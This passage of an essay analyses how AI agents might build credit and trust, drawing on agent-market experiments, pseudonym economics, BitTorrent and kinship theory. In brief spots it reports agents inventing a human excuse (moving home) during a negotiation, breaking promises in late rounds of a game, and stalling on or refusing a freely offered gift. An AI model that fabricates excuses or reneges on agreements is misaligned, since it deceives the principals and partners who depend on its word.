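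These figures are weak evidence about trade. A comment takes an agent almost no effort and creates no obligation, so an agent that ignores comments might still repay a debt. A few very active accounts can also lower the average. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 0.16 per cent of posts attracted more than half of all comments, and a handful of bots wrote most of those comments. Hou and Ji (2026) add in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* that people write the agents' prompts and goals, so low reciprocity may reflect those people's choices.

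Some agents formed lasting ties. *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026) examined 4,212 posts on an agent platform. Posts that invited a reply had two to three times the odds of leading to a continued two-way exchange with a particular agent, although a simpler keyword-based method showed no such link. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and enforced their communities' norms.

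Zerhoudi and colleagues offer the best explanation for the lack of reciprocity. Every 30 minutes, a typical agent fetches a list of steps from Moltbook and carries them out, with no lasting memory of earlier sessions. Agents followed the steps on the list and ignored general advice. Moltbook encouraged them to upvote good posts, but this had little effect until upvoting became an explicit step. Over the whole period, 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes, so an agent could learn almost nothing from votes about whom to trust.

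In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every receiver had to file a report and reporting was free. Camera and Casari's players could pay to file a report but usually didn't. If the publisher wanted its agent to benefit from gossip, it would have to make the agent routinely read the reports on a customer before starting work and file one afterwards. Other principals would have to do the same with their agents, and the reports would be of little use if a cheat could return under a new name.

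## AI agents trading with barter, IOUs and money

In the reputation and gossip experiments, agents mostly decided whether to help and had no goods to swap or IOUs to issue. Imas and Krishnan gave agents goods and varied the rules for trading them to test whether markets of AI agents would still need money.

### One puzzle under four sets of rules

Each of N agents starts with one good and wants another. The game lasts several rounds, and each agent takes one action per round. An agent succeeds if it gets the good it wants. Imas and Krishnan tried four sets of rules:

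| Rules | What they added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Barter** | Nothing; agents negotiate swaps in pairs | Worked in very small markets, but success fell below 50% by 8 to 12 agents |
| **Central planner** | A planner that knows what everyone has and wants | Slightly better than barter |
| **IOUs** | Agents can give each other promises | A few more trades, but no success in larger markets |
| **Exchange with money** | Agents post bids and offers and see the outcomes | 100% success |

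The exchange was also quick. In a run with eight agents, it received 23 messages and sent 23, about three each way per agent. Prices never changed during the run.

Imas and Krishnan conclude that markets of AI agents need money and other institutions designed for them. The exchange clearly did best, but their explanation for why barter failed is weaker. They blame the number of possible pairs of agents, which they describe as growing exceptionally fast. It grows only with the square of the number of agents, far slower than exponential growth. Twelve agents form only 66 pairs, and a computer could check thousands in a fraction of a second.

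The main obstacle is that, in a market of eight agents, only about one on average can barter directly. Any success rate above one in eight means some agents took goods they didn't want in order to pass them on, so a rate a little below 50 per cent would be better than it sounds.

### Why the planner should have succeeded

Every agent in the exchange got what it wanted. Unless the exchange had spare goods, a planner with full information could have found a way to satisfy everyone by following each cycle of wants, then carried it out in one round.

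Even if the rules allowed only swaps between pairs, two rounds would be enough for a market of any size. Suppose eight agents form one cycle. Agent 1 wants agent 8's good, agent 2 wants agent 1's, agent 3 wants agent 2's, and so on. The planner could order these swaps:

1. In the first round, 1 swaps with 7, 2 with 6, and 3 with 5.
2. In the second round, 1 swaps with 8, 2 with 7, 3 with 6, and 4 with 5.

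All eight agents now have what they want, but after the first round none did, and six were holding goods they had no use for. An agent free to refuse might have rejected such a swap because it couldn't see the benefit. The planner may also have made a bad plan. In either case, the models failed at a task that a short conventional program could do, so the result isn't evidence against planning as a method.

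Imas and Krishnan compare the planner's difficulties to those described by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Their planner started with all the knowledge it needed, so the experiment didn't test Hayek's argument.

### Why IOUs did not become money

When a reader asked what had gone wrong with the IOUs, Rohit Krishnan replied that the agents "never made the leap". They made some individual deals but went no further unless explicitly told that something was money and that they should use it. But in conversation, the models identified turning IOUs into money as sensible.

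Imas and Krishnan infer that AI agents lack a human instinct for inventing money, but no people played their game for comparison. People may need practice too, as the students in Bigoni and colleagues' experiment did with tokens. Menger's traders also had to learn from one another over time.

The game also gave agents little reason to honour an IOU. Suppose agent A gives its good to agent B in return for a promise. B now has the only good it wanted, so it gains nothing from further trade. B would lose nothing by giving A its own unwanted good, but A can't punish B for refusing. The experiment's description includes no penalty for default or reputations, and Imas and Krishnan list reputation among the institutions that agents still need. One reader suggested adding reputations, memories of failed trades and time pressure.

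Goods were also a poor choice for testing IOUs, because agents could pass on the goods themselves. If B owns one good, a promise of that good can do little in trade that the good itself can't. IOUs would add much more in a market for services, which agents can't pass on.

It is also unclear how much of the exchange's success came from money. The exchange gave agents a common currency, a single place to trade and an easy procedure of selling one good and buying another. Imas and Krishnan also acknowledge that they assumed it would work smoothly. To measure the effect of money alone, they could compare this exchange with an equally reliable one that uses no currency and instead finds cycles of agents in which each wants what the next one has.

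### Anthropic's office markets

In those experiments every agent knew exactly what it wanted, but an agent that trades for a person has to find out what that person wants and may get it wrong.

For one week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They haggled in ordinary language on the company's messaging system and agreed to deals without checking with the employees they represented.

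Prices were in dollars, but buyers didn't pay sellers directly. Each employee had a budget of $100, and at the end Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus the value of what they had sold and minus the value of what they had bought. Someone who sold a bicycle for $65 and spent $20 would have received $145. In effect, Anthropic kept an account for each person and paid the balance once, so the agents didn't need to ask whether a buyer could pay.

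Anthropic also ran simulated versions of the market in which some agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and others used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each. When both models sold the same item in different runs, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a substantial difference given the median price of $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

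A principal would find it even harder to notice a bad deal in gift exchange, because there are no prices to compare. A weaker agent might give away too many favours or accept poor returns for years.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was closer to barter. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Anthropic's summary of the design mentions no price or token.

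To test how well the agents knew their principals' tastes, Anthropic had each participant rank ten books and compared the ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of the 45 possible pairs, about five pairs more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic nevertheless calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat.

Mistakes of this kind matter more in barter than in trade for money. For a swap to benefit both people, each agent must judge correctly whether its principal would prefer the other book. If each has a 61 per cent chance of being right and their errors are independent, both are right only 37 per cent of the time. With money, only the buyer's agent has to judge a book, because the seller's agent knows that its principal can use dollars.

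Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the participants. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the earlier market, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

### Three agents that could break their promises

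The sociologist George Homans proposed in 1958 that social life is a kind of exchange, in which people weigh rewards against costs and repeat what has worked. *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) tested the theory on three agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Each agent specialised in one of three resources. Agents started with five units of every resource and received 15 more of their own speciality each round. A single unit was worth 1 point, a pair of different resources 4, and a set of all three 9. In each of ten rounds, the agents first negotiated, then decided simultaneously how much to hand over. They could break their promises, but everyone saw what they had done.

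The gains from trade were large. Counting only the 15 units each agent received per round, an agent that didn't trade had 15 points. If every agent gave five units to each of the others, all three had five complete sets, worth 45 points. But if one agent promised to do this and then kept all its own units, it had five sets and ten spare units, worth 55 points, while the other two had only 20 points each.

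If both victims then stopped trading with the cheat permanently, its score would fall from 45 points a round to 15. Cheating therefore gained 10 points once and lost 30 in every later round, so an agent did better by staying honest as long as the continuation factor was above 0.25. In the last round, cheating gained the 10 points with no later loss.

The agents behaved roughly as this suggests. They began with small trades, moved on to larger ones, and broke more promises near the end. The value of later trades with the offender fell by a third after a small breach, by about two-thirds after a medium one, and by 97 per cent after a large one.

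Wang and colleagues take this as support for Homans's theory, but they had already prompted the agents to behave in much this way. They recommended small trades early on and told agents to offer only one or two units to a partner that had broken an agreement. They also told the agents that betrayal had historically been more common near the end of the game.

The agents' apparent progress from requiring security to offering credit also came from the prompt. Agents rated each partner from 1 to 5, and the prompt described how to treat partners at each level. At the lowest level, an agent should demand collateral, something of value it can keep if the partner defaults. At the next level it could offer limited credit, and at the fourth it could allow "payment cycles", or payment at intervals. At the highest level, partners could pool their resources. A developer could reuse this scale.

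The agents also had little choice of partner, since each resource came from only one supplier. An agent that stopped trading with one of the other two could earn at most about 30 points a round by sharing equally with the remaining one, instead of 45, so it had good reason to forgive. When Wang and colleagues extended the game by ten rounds, the agents resumed trading after betrayals. Three human players who each faced two agents programmed to betray them also kept trading, but three people are too few for a useful comparison.

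In another test, some agents had instructions to seek mutual benefit and others to maximise their own gain. The cooperative agents finished with an average of 343 points and the selfish ones with 300. Scores varied widely and there were only five runs of three agents, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

### A town where money stopped moving

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) ran a much larger simulation based on a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. One hundred agents worked shifts, ran businesses and bought food. Each had a wallet and a bank balance from the start, so they didn't need to invent money. The actions that Regmi and colleagues name include setting prices and paying another agent, but not lending or recording a debt.

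The agents had a currency but barely circulated it. When the researchers raised the tourist arrival rate twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times. Wages hardly changed, and owners changed only about 0.3 per cent of their menu prices.

In another test, 20 randomly chosen agents received a grant of 5,000 Nepalese rupees each. Nearly 13 simulated days later, they held 96.7 per cent of it. That is a short time to spend a windfall, but by two estimates the agents had spent only 3 to 4 per cent, whereas Regmi and colleagues cite typical figures of 20 to 50 per cent for human households.

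Agents that save like this could cause serious trouble in a mutual credit system such as Sardex, where all balances add up to zero. If some members have earned 5,000 credits and never spend them, the others together owe 5,000 that they can't work off. A ledger for AI agents might therefore need to limit how many credits an agent can hold, as well as how much it can owe.

Regmi and colleagues also removed the agents' tools for writing and searching memories, and detected no effect on the economy. This fits Kocherlakota's argument that money can substitute for memory, since an agent that pays the listed price for a meal doesn't need to remember the seller. But the comparison used only six matched pairs of runs, too few to rule out a real effect. It also isn't evidence that agents trading on credit could do without memory.

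Replacing the model had much larger effects. When the researchers switched from Qwen3.8-27B to gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they compared changed, and the median agent's wealth fell by 23 per cent.

The agents had few chances to arrange favours or informal loans. Between 94 and 97 per cent of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could have. One agent could still have paid another as a loan, but the two would have had trouble agreeing on when to repay it.

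### Refusing a gift of five dollars

Gift exchange requires agents that will accept gifts. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, a paper for the joke conference SIGBOVIK, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents the details of a $5 prepaid card. They thanked each agent for its help and told it to spend the money however it liked.

None of the eleven agents bought anything for itself. Seven refused, one stalled, and three chose to give the money to charity, though one of the three needed a person to complete the payment.

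People who refuse a gift may be rejecting a relationship, but the agents gave different reasons. Claude Code said that it had no personal desires and no use for purchases. Codex treated the card number as a security leak and advised the researchers to freeze the card. An agent running on Minimax 2.5 decided that the offer was a scam. Cesarano and colleagues do not report any agent refusing because it wanted to avoid owing something in return.

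The test therefore shows more about how agents handle card numbers than about how they handle gifts. The researchers also presented the money as thanks for past help, so it was more like a return gift than the start of a new exchange. In a better test, one agent would offer another free computing time or a translation, then ask for a favour a week later.

A principal's permission may also affect how an agent trades. In Anthropic's dollar market, an employee told her agent that it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Another employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and a colleague's agent eventually accepted.

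While discussing the dog, an agent said its reply was slow because it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The invented excuse did no harm here, but one like it would matter in gift exchange, where a partner often has to decide whether a late return has a good explanation.

### Debt, trust and choice of partner

None of these markets is good evidence that AI agents will develop a credit system on their own. Imas and Krishnan's agents made some use of IOUs, but only after the researchers had provided them. The Homans agents extended trust gradually and withdrew it from cheats, as their prompts told them to.

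The cooperation among Claude agents in Vallinder and Hughes's helping game is still the best evidence for trust that wasn't built into the rules, though even there the researchers supplied accurate records.

In Anthropic's markets, agents searched through offers and chose whom to deal with, without detailed instructions. They had reason to compare goods and prices rather than honesty, because the participants were colleagues and, in the dollar market, Anthropic settled the accounts.

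These experiments gave debt and trust little chance to develop, so they can't show that agents are unable to develop them. A fair test would have agents trade services over many rounds without a currency. The agents would need different things at different times, have several possible suppliers, and be able to deliver late or default. Researchers would give them a way to record promises but no advice on when to lend, and could compare agents that keep their names and memories with agents that lose them partway through.

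## Agents that can forget or change their names

An agent that gives credit expects that the debtor will still be there later, that it will be recognisable, and that somebody will remember the debt. People rarely have to think about this, because a neighbour who borrows a cow in May will still be recognisable in October. With AI agents, any of these three expectations may fail, and the effects compound.

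If the chance of another round is 0.9, a creditor can safely lend nine rounds of surplus. Suppose each round also brings a one-in-ten chance that the creditor stops recognising the debtor, and a separate one-in-ten chance that it loses its record of how the debtor behaved. A debtor that defaults then loses future trade only until one of these happens. The chance that this penalty lasts another round is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the credit limit falls from nine rounds of surplus to 0.729/0.271, or about 2.7.

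*The Cognitive Foundations of Economic Exchange* (Diau, 2025) proposes that reciprocity needs three abilities: recognising individuals, estimating how likely each one is to return a favour, and noticing whether dealing with them takes more than it gives back. Diau takes these from studies of apes and young children. Chimpanzees, for example, return grooming after delays of several days. The paper reports no experiments, and a companion paper, *Reciprocity as the Foundational Substrate of Society* (Diau, 2025), leaves simulations to future work. The list is sensible, but apes and children can't change their identities or run as several copies, so studies of them can't show how to deal with partners that can.

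### Sessions, memory stores and copies

An AI agent works in sessions. Within a session, the model can use only the text in its context window, which has a maximum size. When the session ends, the agent keeps only what other software has saved.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans research and creates other agents to search in parallel. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted from it in June 2025, noted that the system had to work around a limit of 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and needed a separate memory mechanism. A favour that an agent promises early in a long job can drop out of its context before the job ends. An agent created for a single search is an even worse debtor because it may be gone within minutes, so only the lead agent or the principal could sensibly owe anything for its work.

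An agent's saved memories can change too. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and curates the memories. Dreaming is meant to make the agent better at its work, so it might easily discard a record that the agent owes somebody a code check, because that record helps only the creditor. A principal could also delete the record on purpose. Debts should therefore be recorded outside these memories, in a log that both sides sign and keep copies of, like a split tally.

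A principal may also replace an agent's model but keep its name. The debts can carry over if the principal owes them, but the record of past conduct becomes a weaker guide to future conduct. In the simulated Nepalese town, changing the model altered every outcome the researchers compared. A cautious creditor could lower the agent's credit limit after such a change and raise it again as the new model repays, but it would need to know which model did which job.

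Copies cause the opposite problem, because one name may cover many agents. If the publisher runs ten copies of its agent and each keeps its own account, the software firm's agent can borrow 40 cents from each and owe the publisher $4. Copies of the software firm's agent could also promise the same free hour of computing to ten different creditors. All copies of an agent need to share one account and check it before each job.

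Two agents that share a model are still separate debtors. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes an Anthropic test that put three identical Claude instances on separate machines and gave them contradictory tasks involving the same server. A creditor that knew only that it was dealing with Claude could not tell which of the three owed it something.

### Money for traders who forget

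Economists often assume that traders are anonymous to explain why people need money. Temzelides and Yu (2004), in *Lack-of-Recall and Centralized Monetary Trade*, assume instead that traders forget. In their model, the same people meet in one market every round. Half of them have plenty in odd rounds and little in even ones, and the other half have the reverse. The traders remember the plan they agreed on at the start, but not whether anyone has followed it.

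In Temzelides and Yu's model, nobody trades without money, because a trader with plenty has no reason to share when nobody will remember it by the next round. Temzelides and Yu then give one token to each trader that starts with little. A trader with plenty now sells some of its goods for a token and spends the token when its own supply is low.

Suppose one agent has 9 units of computing and another has 1, and they switch places every week. The value of computing to an agent is the square root of the amount, so without trade each agent gets 3 in a good week and 1 in a bad one. If the agent with 9 units always sells 4 of them for one token, both have 5 units every week, worth about 2.24 to each. The seller gives up 0.76 now to gain 1.24 next week, so selling is worthwhile when the continuation factor is above 0.76/1.24, or about 0.62.

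The token is a receipt, as in Kocherlakota's argument, but here even the agent that earned it needs the reminder.

Forgetting has to be thorough to stop traders from keeping one another honest. Temzelides and Yu point out that when a limited number of traders share one market, a trader who remembers its own past can tell when somebody held back, because it receives slightly less than planned. If everybody remembers that much, patient traders can enforce honesty by threatening to stop all trade, even without a public record.

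The model fits AI agents only loosely. An agent that keeps a wallet between sessions can presumably also keep notes, including signed IOUs. Tokens still spare it from having to find a particular debtor, because anyone in the market will take them, whereas only the issuer or its principal can honour an IOU for a code check.

### What a new name should cost

A debtor can also change its name so that others no longer connect it with its debts. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) examines this problem on the early internet, where a banned user could return within minutes under a new email address.

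In their model, random pairs of players play a Prisoner's Dilemma each round. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see what each name has done.

When names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing each cheater for one round. The cheater gains 1 by defecting, then gets −1 instead of 1 in the next round, a loss of 2. If players can change names freely, the cheater can return as a newcomer and lose nothing. Threatening to end all cooperation after any defection would still deter cheating, but in a large group somebody defects by mistake almost every round, so cooperation would soon end.

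A sturdier rule is to make newcomers pay dues. A newcomer cooperates with the players who have a good record, called veterans, and they sometimes defect on it. Let q be the chance that a veteran does so. Veterans make up a share 1 − α of the players, so a newcomer's expected payoff in its first round is

1 − 2q(1 − α)

A veteran expects 1 + qα, since it occasionally collects dues. It is therefore better to be a veteran than a newcomer by q(2 − α). A veteran that cheats gains 1 now, and with probability 1 − α it is still playing in the next round and has to pay dues again. Cheating and re-entry stop paying when

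(1 − α) × q(2 − α) ≥ 1

so the smallest sufficient q is 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]. This agrees with Friedman and Resnick's formula for a large group in which mistakes are rare. The last column of the table uses their result that dues lower the average payoff by α/(2 − α).

| Players leaving each round | Smallest chance of defecting on a newcomer | Payoff lost to dues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 58% | 5% |
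| 20% | 69% | 11% |
| 25% | 76% | 14% |

If more than about 38 per cent of players left each round, the required chance would exceed 100 per cent, and one round of dues could no longer deter cheats. Agents that exist for a single task could easily have turnover that high.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, when agents can change names freely, the group is large and mistakes occasionally happen, no equilibrium does significantly better than one that penalizes all newcomers for what cheats do, though this seems unfair to the honest ones. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) took an evolutionary approach and likewise found that re-entry makes otherwise stable strategies less stable.

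### Dues for an agent on credit

By the same reasoning, if an agent saves G by defaulting and can return under a new name one round later, the smallest due that deters it is G/δ, where δ is the continuation factor. Suppose the software firm's agent owes 40 cents and δ is 0.9. If it has to repay in money, the smallest sufficient due is about 44 cents. If it can repay with four code checks that cost it 2 cents each, defaulting saves it only 8 cents, so a due of 9 cents is enough.

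Perhaps surprisingly, free names don't reduce the largest debt that a relationship can support. If honest trade brings a newcomer a surplus of s per round, it will pay at most s/(1 − δ) to enter, which is all it expects to earn. Since the due has to be at least G/δ, the largest safe debt is

δs/(1 − δ)

This is the same limit as for a debtor with a permanent name, but newcomers now bear the cost. With s = 1 and δ = 0.9, a limit of 9 requires a due of 10, which takes everything a newcomer would earn. A limit of 4.5 requires a due of 5 and leaves the newcomer half. Markets that want newcomers should therefore keep debts well below the maximum.

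Dues needn't be money. Friedman and Resnick report that people who traded cards for the game Magic online expected a person without a reputation to send their card first. New buyers on eBay might have to wait for a cheque to clear before the seller posted the goods. The code checker, which has no money, could therefore meet its dues by checking code for agents with established records. But the dues must go to somebody whom later creditors trust, or a cheat could send them to a second name of its own.

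An entry fee is simpler and lets everyone treat newcomers well from the start, but it works badly when some agents are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick consider an example where 10 per cent of players leave each round and money matters a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. A poor player expects to earn 10 over its stay, so it won't pay more than that. Deterring a rich player from cheating takes a fee of about 111, which keeps the poor out. A bond, which a player gets back if it behaves, needs an authority to decide who has misbehaved.

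Friedman and Resnick propose a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary gives each person only one such name for each field of activity, and the name needn't reveal who the person is. They compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals a chosen name inside, and the intermediary signs the outside without opening it, which copies the signature onto the letter. Others then refuse to deal with anyone who lacks such a name. Ton van Deursen, in slides also titled *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, notes that broadening the field increases accountability but reduces anonymity.

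For AI agents, the one name would have to belong to the principal, since a principal can start as many agents as it likes. A principal could still get another name by setting up another company, which is cheap in many countries.

### Gifts at the start of a relationship

Dues require a public record that shows who is new. Two strangers can do without such a record if they exchange gifts when they first meet, according to *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation* (Carmichael and Macleod, 1997). In the paper's model, partners can leave at any time and nobody knows what a new partner did before. A player who cheats one partner after another has to buy a new gift each time, while an honest player buys one and stays with the same partner.

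Corbett (2008), in *Gift Giving Between Computational Agents in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, sets out the condition. Let A be the payoff when both cooperate, B the payoff from cheating a cooperator, and 1 the payoff when both defect. If a match has a chance ρ of surviving each round, the cost g of the gift has to satisfy

(B − A)/ρ < g < (A − 1)/(1 − ρ)

The gift must cost at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance of continuing, which is also the formula for the smallest due. If the gift costs more than the upper bound, the relationship isn't worth it. Corbett's simulations used A = 10 and B = 19. With those values and ρ = 0.75, the gift has to cost between 12 and 36.

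Here g is the cost to the giver minus the value to the receiver. If each gave the other something equally useful, the gifts would cancel out and deter no cheats, so a good gift is nearly useless to the receiver. It must also lose its value quickly. Otherwise a cheat could buy one gift and then keep passing on the last one it received, and Corbett notes that such "parasite recyclers" can take over a population. Flowers meet both conditions. Kula shells don't meet the second, since people are supposed to pass them on, but Kula partners know each other for life and don't need a gift to tell an honest stranger from a cheat.

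Two AI agents could each set the other a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computing to solve. Each answer would be useless to anyone else, so neither agent could reuse one. But this wastes computing that a newcomer could have used to do real work for a veteran, and Friedman and Resnick find that dues transferred to veterans are more efficient than dues that benefit nobody. Puzzles make the most sense where there is no record of who the veterans are.

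### BitTorrent's small pieces

File sharing is the largest test so far of exchange between programs that have little history with one another. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) describes a system in which people who want the same file send each other parts of it. They rarely stay connected for more than a few hours, and often stay for only a few minutes.

BitTorrent handles this by keeping every exchange small. It cuts a file into pieces, typically a quarter of a megabyte each. Each program uploads to a fixed number of others, four by default, and favours those that have sent to it fastest over the last 20 seconds. It reviews the choice every ten seconds. One program always gets uploads regardless of what it has sent, and every 30 seconds that place passes to another. This lets newcomers get started and helps everyone find better partners.

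A stranger that sends nothing back can take 1.5 megabytes in its 30-second turn at 50 kilobytes a second. Because the loss is limited to that amount, nobody needs to know the stranger's history. Earlier versions of BitTorrent kept long-term balances, but Cohen dropped them because they performed poorly. The value of bandwidth changed too fast for old balances to mean much.

Barter is easier in file sharing than in services for two reasons. First, everyone in a BitTorrent group wants the same file, and each program generally fetches the rarest pieces first, so two programs are likely to each hold a piece that the other lacks. This creates the double coincidence of wants that barter requires. Second, a program can keep a piece and also trade copies of it. A newcomer with nothing to offer can therefore start trading once it receives its first piece, whereas an agent that receives a translation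 can't trade it for another service.

Agents that trade services could still copy the method when both need something now. The publisher's agent could translate one paragraph, then wait for the software firm's agent to check 20 lines of code before translating the next. Neither would be owed more than a paragraph or 20 lines. This doesn't help if one side has no work to request until next month, and it is less useful for jobs that are worth little until they are complete.

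### How BitTyrant exploited generosity

Piatek, Isdal and colleagues showed in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007) that a selfish program could do much better than an ordinary one. They found that BitTorrent users were giving away more than they needed to. Once a program sent about 14 kilobytes a second to a partner, it was almost certain to get something back. A program sending 100 kilobytes a second could cut its rate to 15 and lower its chance of a return by only 1 per cent.

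The program BitTyrant looked for partners that uploaded the most data to it in return for the least. It cut its uploads to a partner by 10 per cent whenever that partner had reciprocated for three rounds, and raised them by 20 per cent if the partner stopped. When it ran beside an ordinary program in 114 real file-sharing groups, the median download was 1.72 times as fast, and a quarter were at least twice as fast. But average performance could fall if everyone used selfish programs that held back their spare capacity.

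A later study, *Unveiling BitTyrant*, traced the gain to the larger number of connections BitTyrant opened rather than to its careful rationing of uploads. Either way, BitTyrant needed no false identities. Trading in small pieces limits what a cheat can take from each partner, but the cheat can still take a little from many partners.

Piatek and colleagues also described two tricks with names, which they left out of BitTyrant because simple fixes would defeat them. In the first, a user could pose as many slow users, each of whom would get its share of free turns. Most programs could already block this by refusing a second connection from the same internet address. Azureus, the most popular program at the time, gave fewer free turns to partners that had taken more than they gave, so the second trick was for a user with a deficit to disconnect and return with a new identifier. Keeping the balances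 by internet address would prevent this.

Both fixes worked because ordinary users found it hard to get many addresses. Companies that run AI agents can rent addresses in bulk, so these fixes would be much less effective against them.

### Records filled by invented partners

On-the-spot swaps miss opportunities for exchange, so computer scientists have looked for ways to let programs earn credit with one partner and use it with another. In *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems*, Seuken, Tang and Parkes (2010) studied systems in which each program reports the work it has done and received, and the others use these reports to decide which programs to help. They designed a rule, Drop-Edge, that disregards certain reports by programs competing for the same help, so that no program can gain by misreporting its own work.

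False identities are harder to deal with. Suppose a cheat does 10 cents' worth of honest work for the publisher's agent, then invents a second name and reports that this name once did 10 cents' worth of work for the cheat. If the publisher's agent gives credit for work done for those who have worked for it, it will do 10 cents' worth of work for the second name. The cheat can repeat this with new names and collect unlimited work in return for the 10 cents' worth it did.

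Seuken and Parkes proved that any accounting rule that passes credit along in this way, and meets a few other reasonable conditions, is open to attacks in which the gain has no limit. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) shows that a rule can resist such attacks if it passes on credit in a weaker form. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* has since re-examined the impossibility result. Some newer designs let false identities gain something but limit the amount by discounting credit at each step from one party to the next.

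An accounting rule uses reports to estimate how far to trust a stranger, and a cheat can write as many reports as it likes. Unlike a credit network, the rule has no credit limits between partners to cap the loss.

### Identifiers, registries and signed credentials

The simplest remedy now in use is a cryptographic key. An agent signs its messages, and anyone can check that today's agent holds the same key as yesterday's. This lets partners recognise an agent that wants to be recognised, but it doesn't stop an agent from coming back under a new name, since software can easily generate a new key.

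ERC-8004, a standard for AI agents first drafted for the Ethereum blockchain in 2025, defines three public registries. One lists agents' identities, another holds ratings that customers can post, and the third holds the results of independent checks on agents' work. A creditor can therefore look up the record of an agent it has never dealt with, even if the agent has no memory of its past dealings.

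The standard warns that false identities can inflate an agent's ratings, and leaves users to decide which raters to believe. It also makes each identity a transferable token, so someone could buy an identity with a good reputation and then cheat under it. A creditor should check when an identity last changed owners, and perhaps treat the new owner as a newcomer.

The payment data suggest that invented customers are a practical concern. Most of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues traced stayed within a single wallet or a cluster of linked wallets. Many of these may have been tests rather than fraud, but a registry that counted each payment as evidence of a satisfied customer would have credited agents for paying themselves.

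There is better evidence that a name can be useful without being expensive. In a laboratory experiment, people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could hide their identities. When hiding was free, some players hid and cooperation failed. When it carried a small charge, almost everyone revealed their identities and cooperated. The players couldn't use a thousand names at once, so the result applies better to honest agents tempted to stay anonymous than to organised fraud.

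An owner-signed credential also links the agent to its principal. The principal signs a statement that lists the agent's key, what the agent may buy or borrow, and when the permission ends. If the software firm replaces its agent, it signs a credential for the new one, and the publisher's agent can keep the old account open. A default can then count against the firm whatever name its next agent uses, and the firm may also act as guarantor.

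The credential's value depends on how much the creditor knows about whoever signed it. The publisher's agent can learn a lot from the signature of a software firm that has traded for ten years, but a signature from a company registered last week is hardly better than a new key. In that case, the agent should ask for dues or keep the first debt small.

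## Kinship and shared liability

Lenders who knew little about a borrower could often turn to the borrower's family. Creditors could sometimes make relatives pay. Maasai heirs inherit livestock debts, and English creditors had debtors imprisoned to put pressure on their families. Kinship also helped exchange between relatives. They shared an interest, since a parent gains when a child eats, and they would almost certainly meet again, so cheating put future exchanges at risk. They also cared what the family thought of them, so cheating one relative could damage their standing with the others.

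AI agents have no relatives, but other arrangements might do some of these jobs.

### Social distance

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in *Stone Age Economics* (1972) that the more socially distant people are, the more they insist on a prompt and equal return. He distinguished three kinds of exchange:

| Kind | Typical partners | Return |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalized reciprocity** | Household and close kin | No set amount or date, and giving continues even if nothing comes back |
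| **Balanced reciprocity** | Others in the same community | A customary equivalent, with little or no delay |
| **Negative reciprocity** | Outsiders | Each side tries to get something for nothing, by haggling or even theft |

Sahlins meant this only for societies without a state. Some of the customs described earlier fit it well. The Samburu, for example, don't make formal livestock loans to their brothers. But Maasai herders also give freely to osotua partners who began as childhood friends, so people can be close without being kin.

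Agents that work for the same principal are the nearest equivalent to a household. If the publisher runs ten agents, they have no reason to charge one another, because the publisher bears all the costs and gets all the benefits.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave shared interest an exact form. According to his rule, which *Dynamical Structure of a Traditional Amazonian Social Network* summarises, natural selection favours helping a relative when

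r × b > c

Here b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose giving away some meat costs a hunter 2 and is worth 10 to someone hungry. Then r must be above 0.2, so the rule favours helping a half-sibling but not a first cousin. The threshold is c/b, as in the helping game, with relatedness replacing the chance of another round.

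Kinship and repeated dealings can also work together. Suppose the hunter counts a cousin's gains and losses at an eighth of his own. Helping the cousin is then a net loss to him of 2 − 10/8 = 0.75, and getting help next time is a net gain of 10 − 2/8 = 9.75. Helping is worthwhile if the chance of another round is above 0.75/9.75, or about 8 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent that strangers need.

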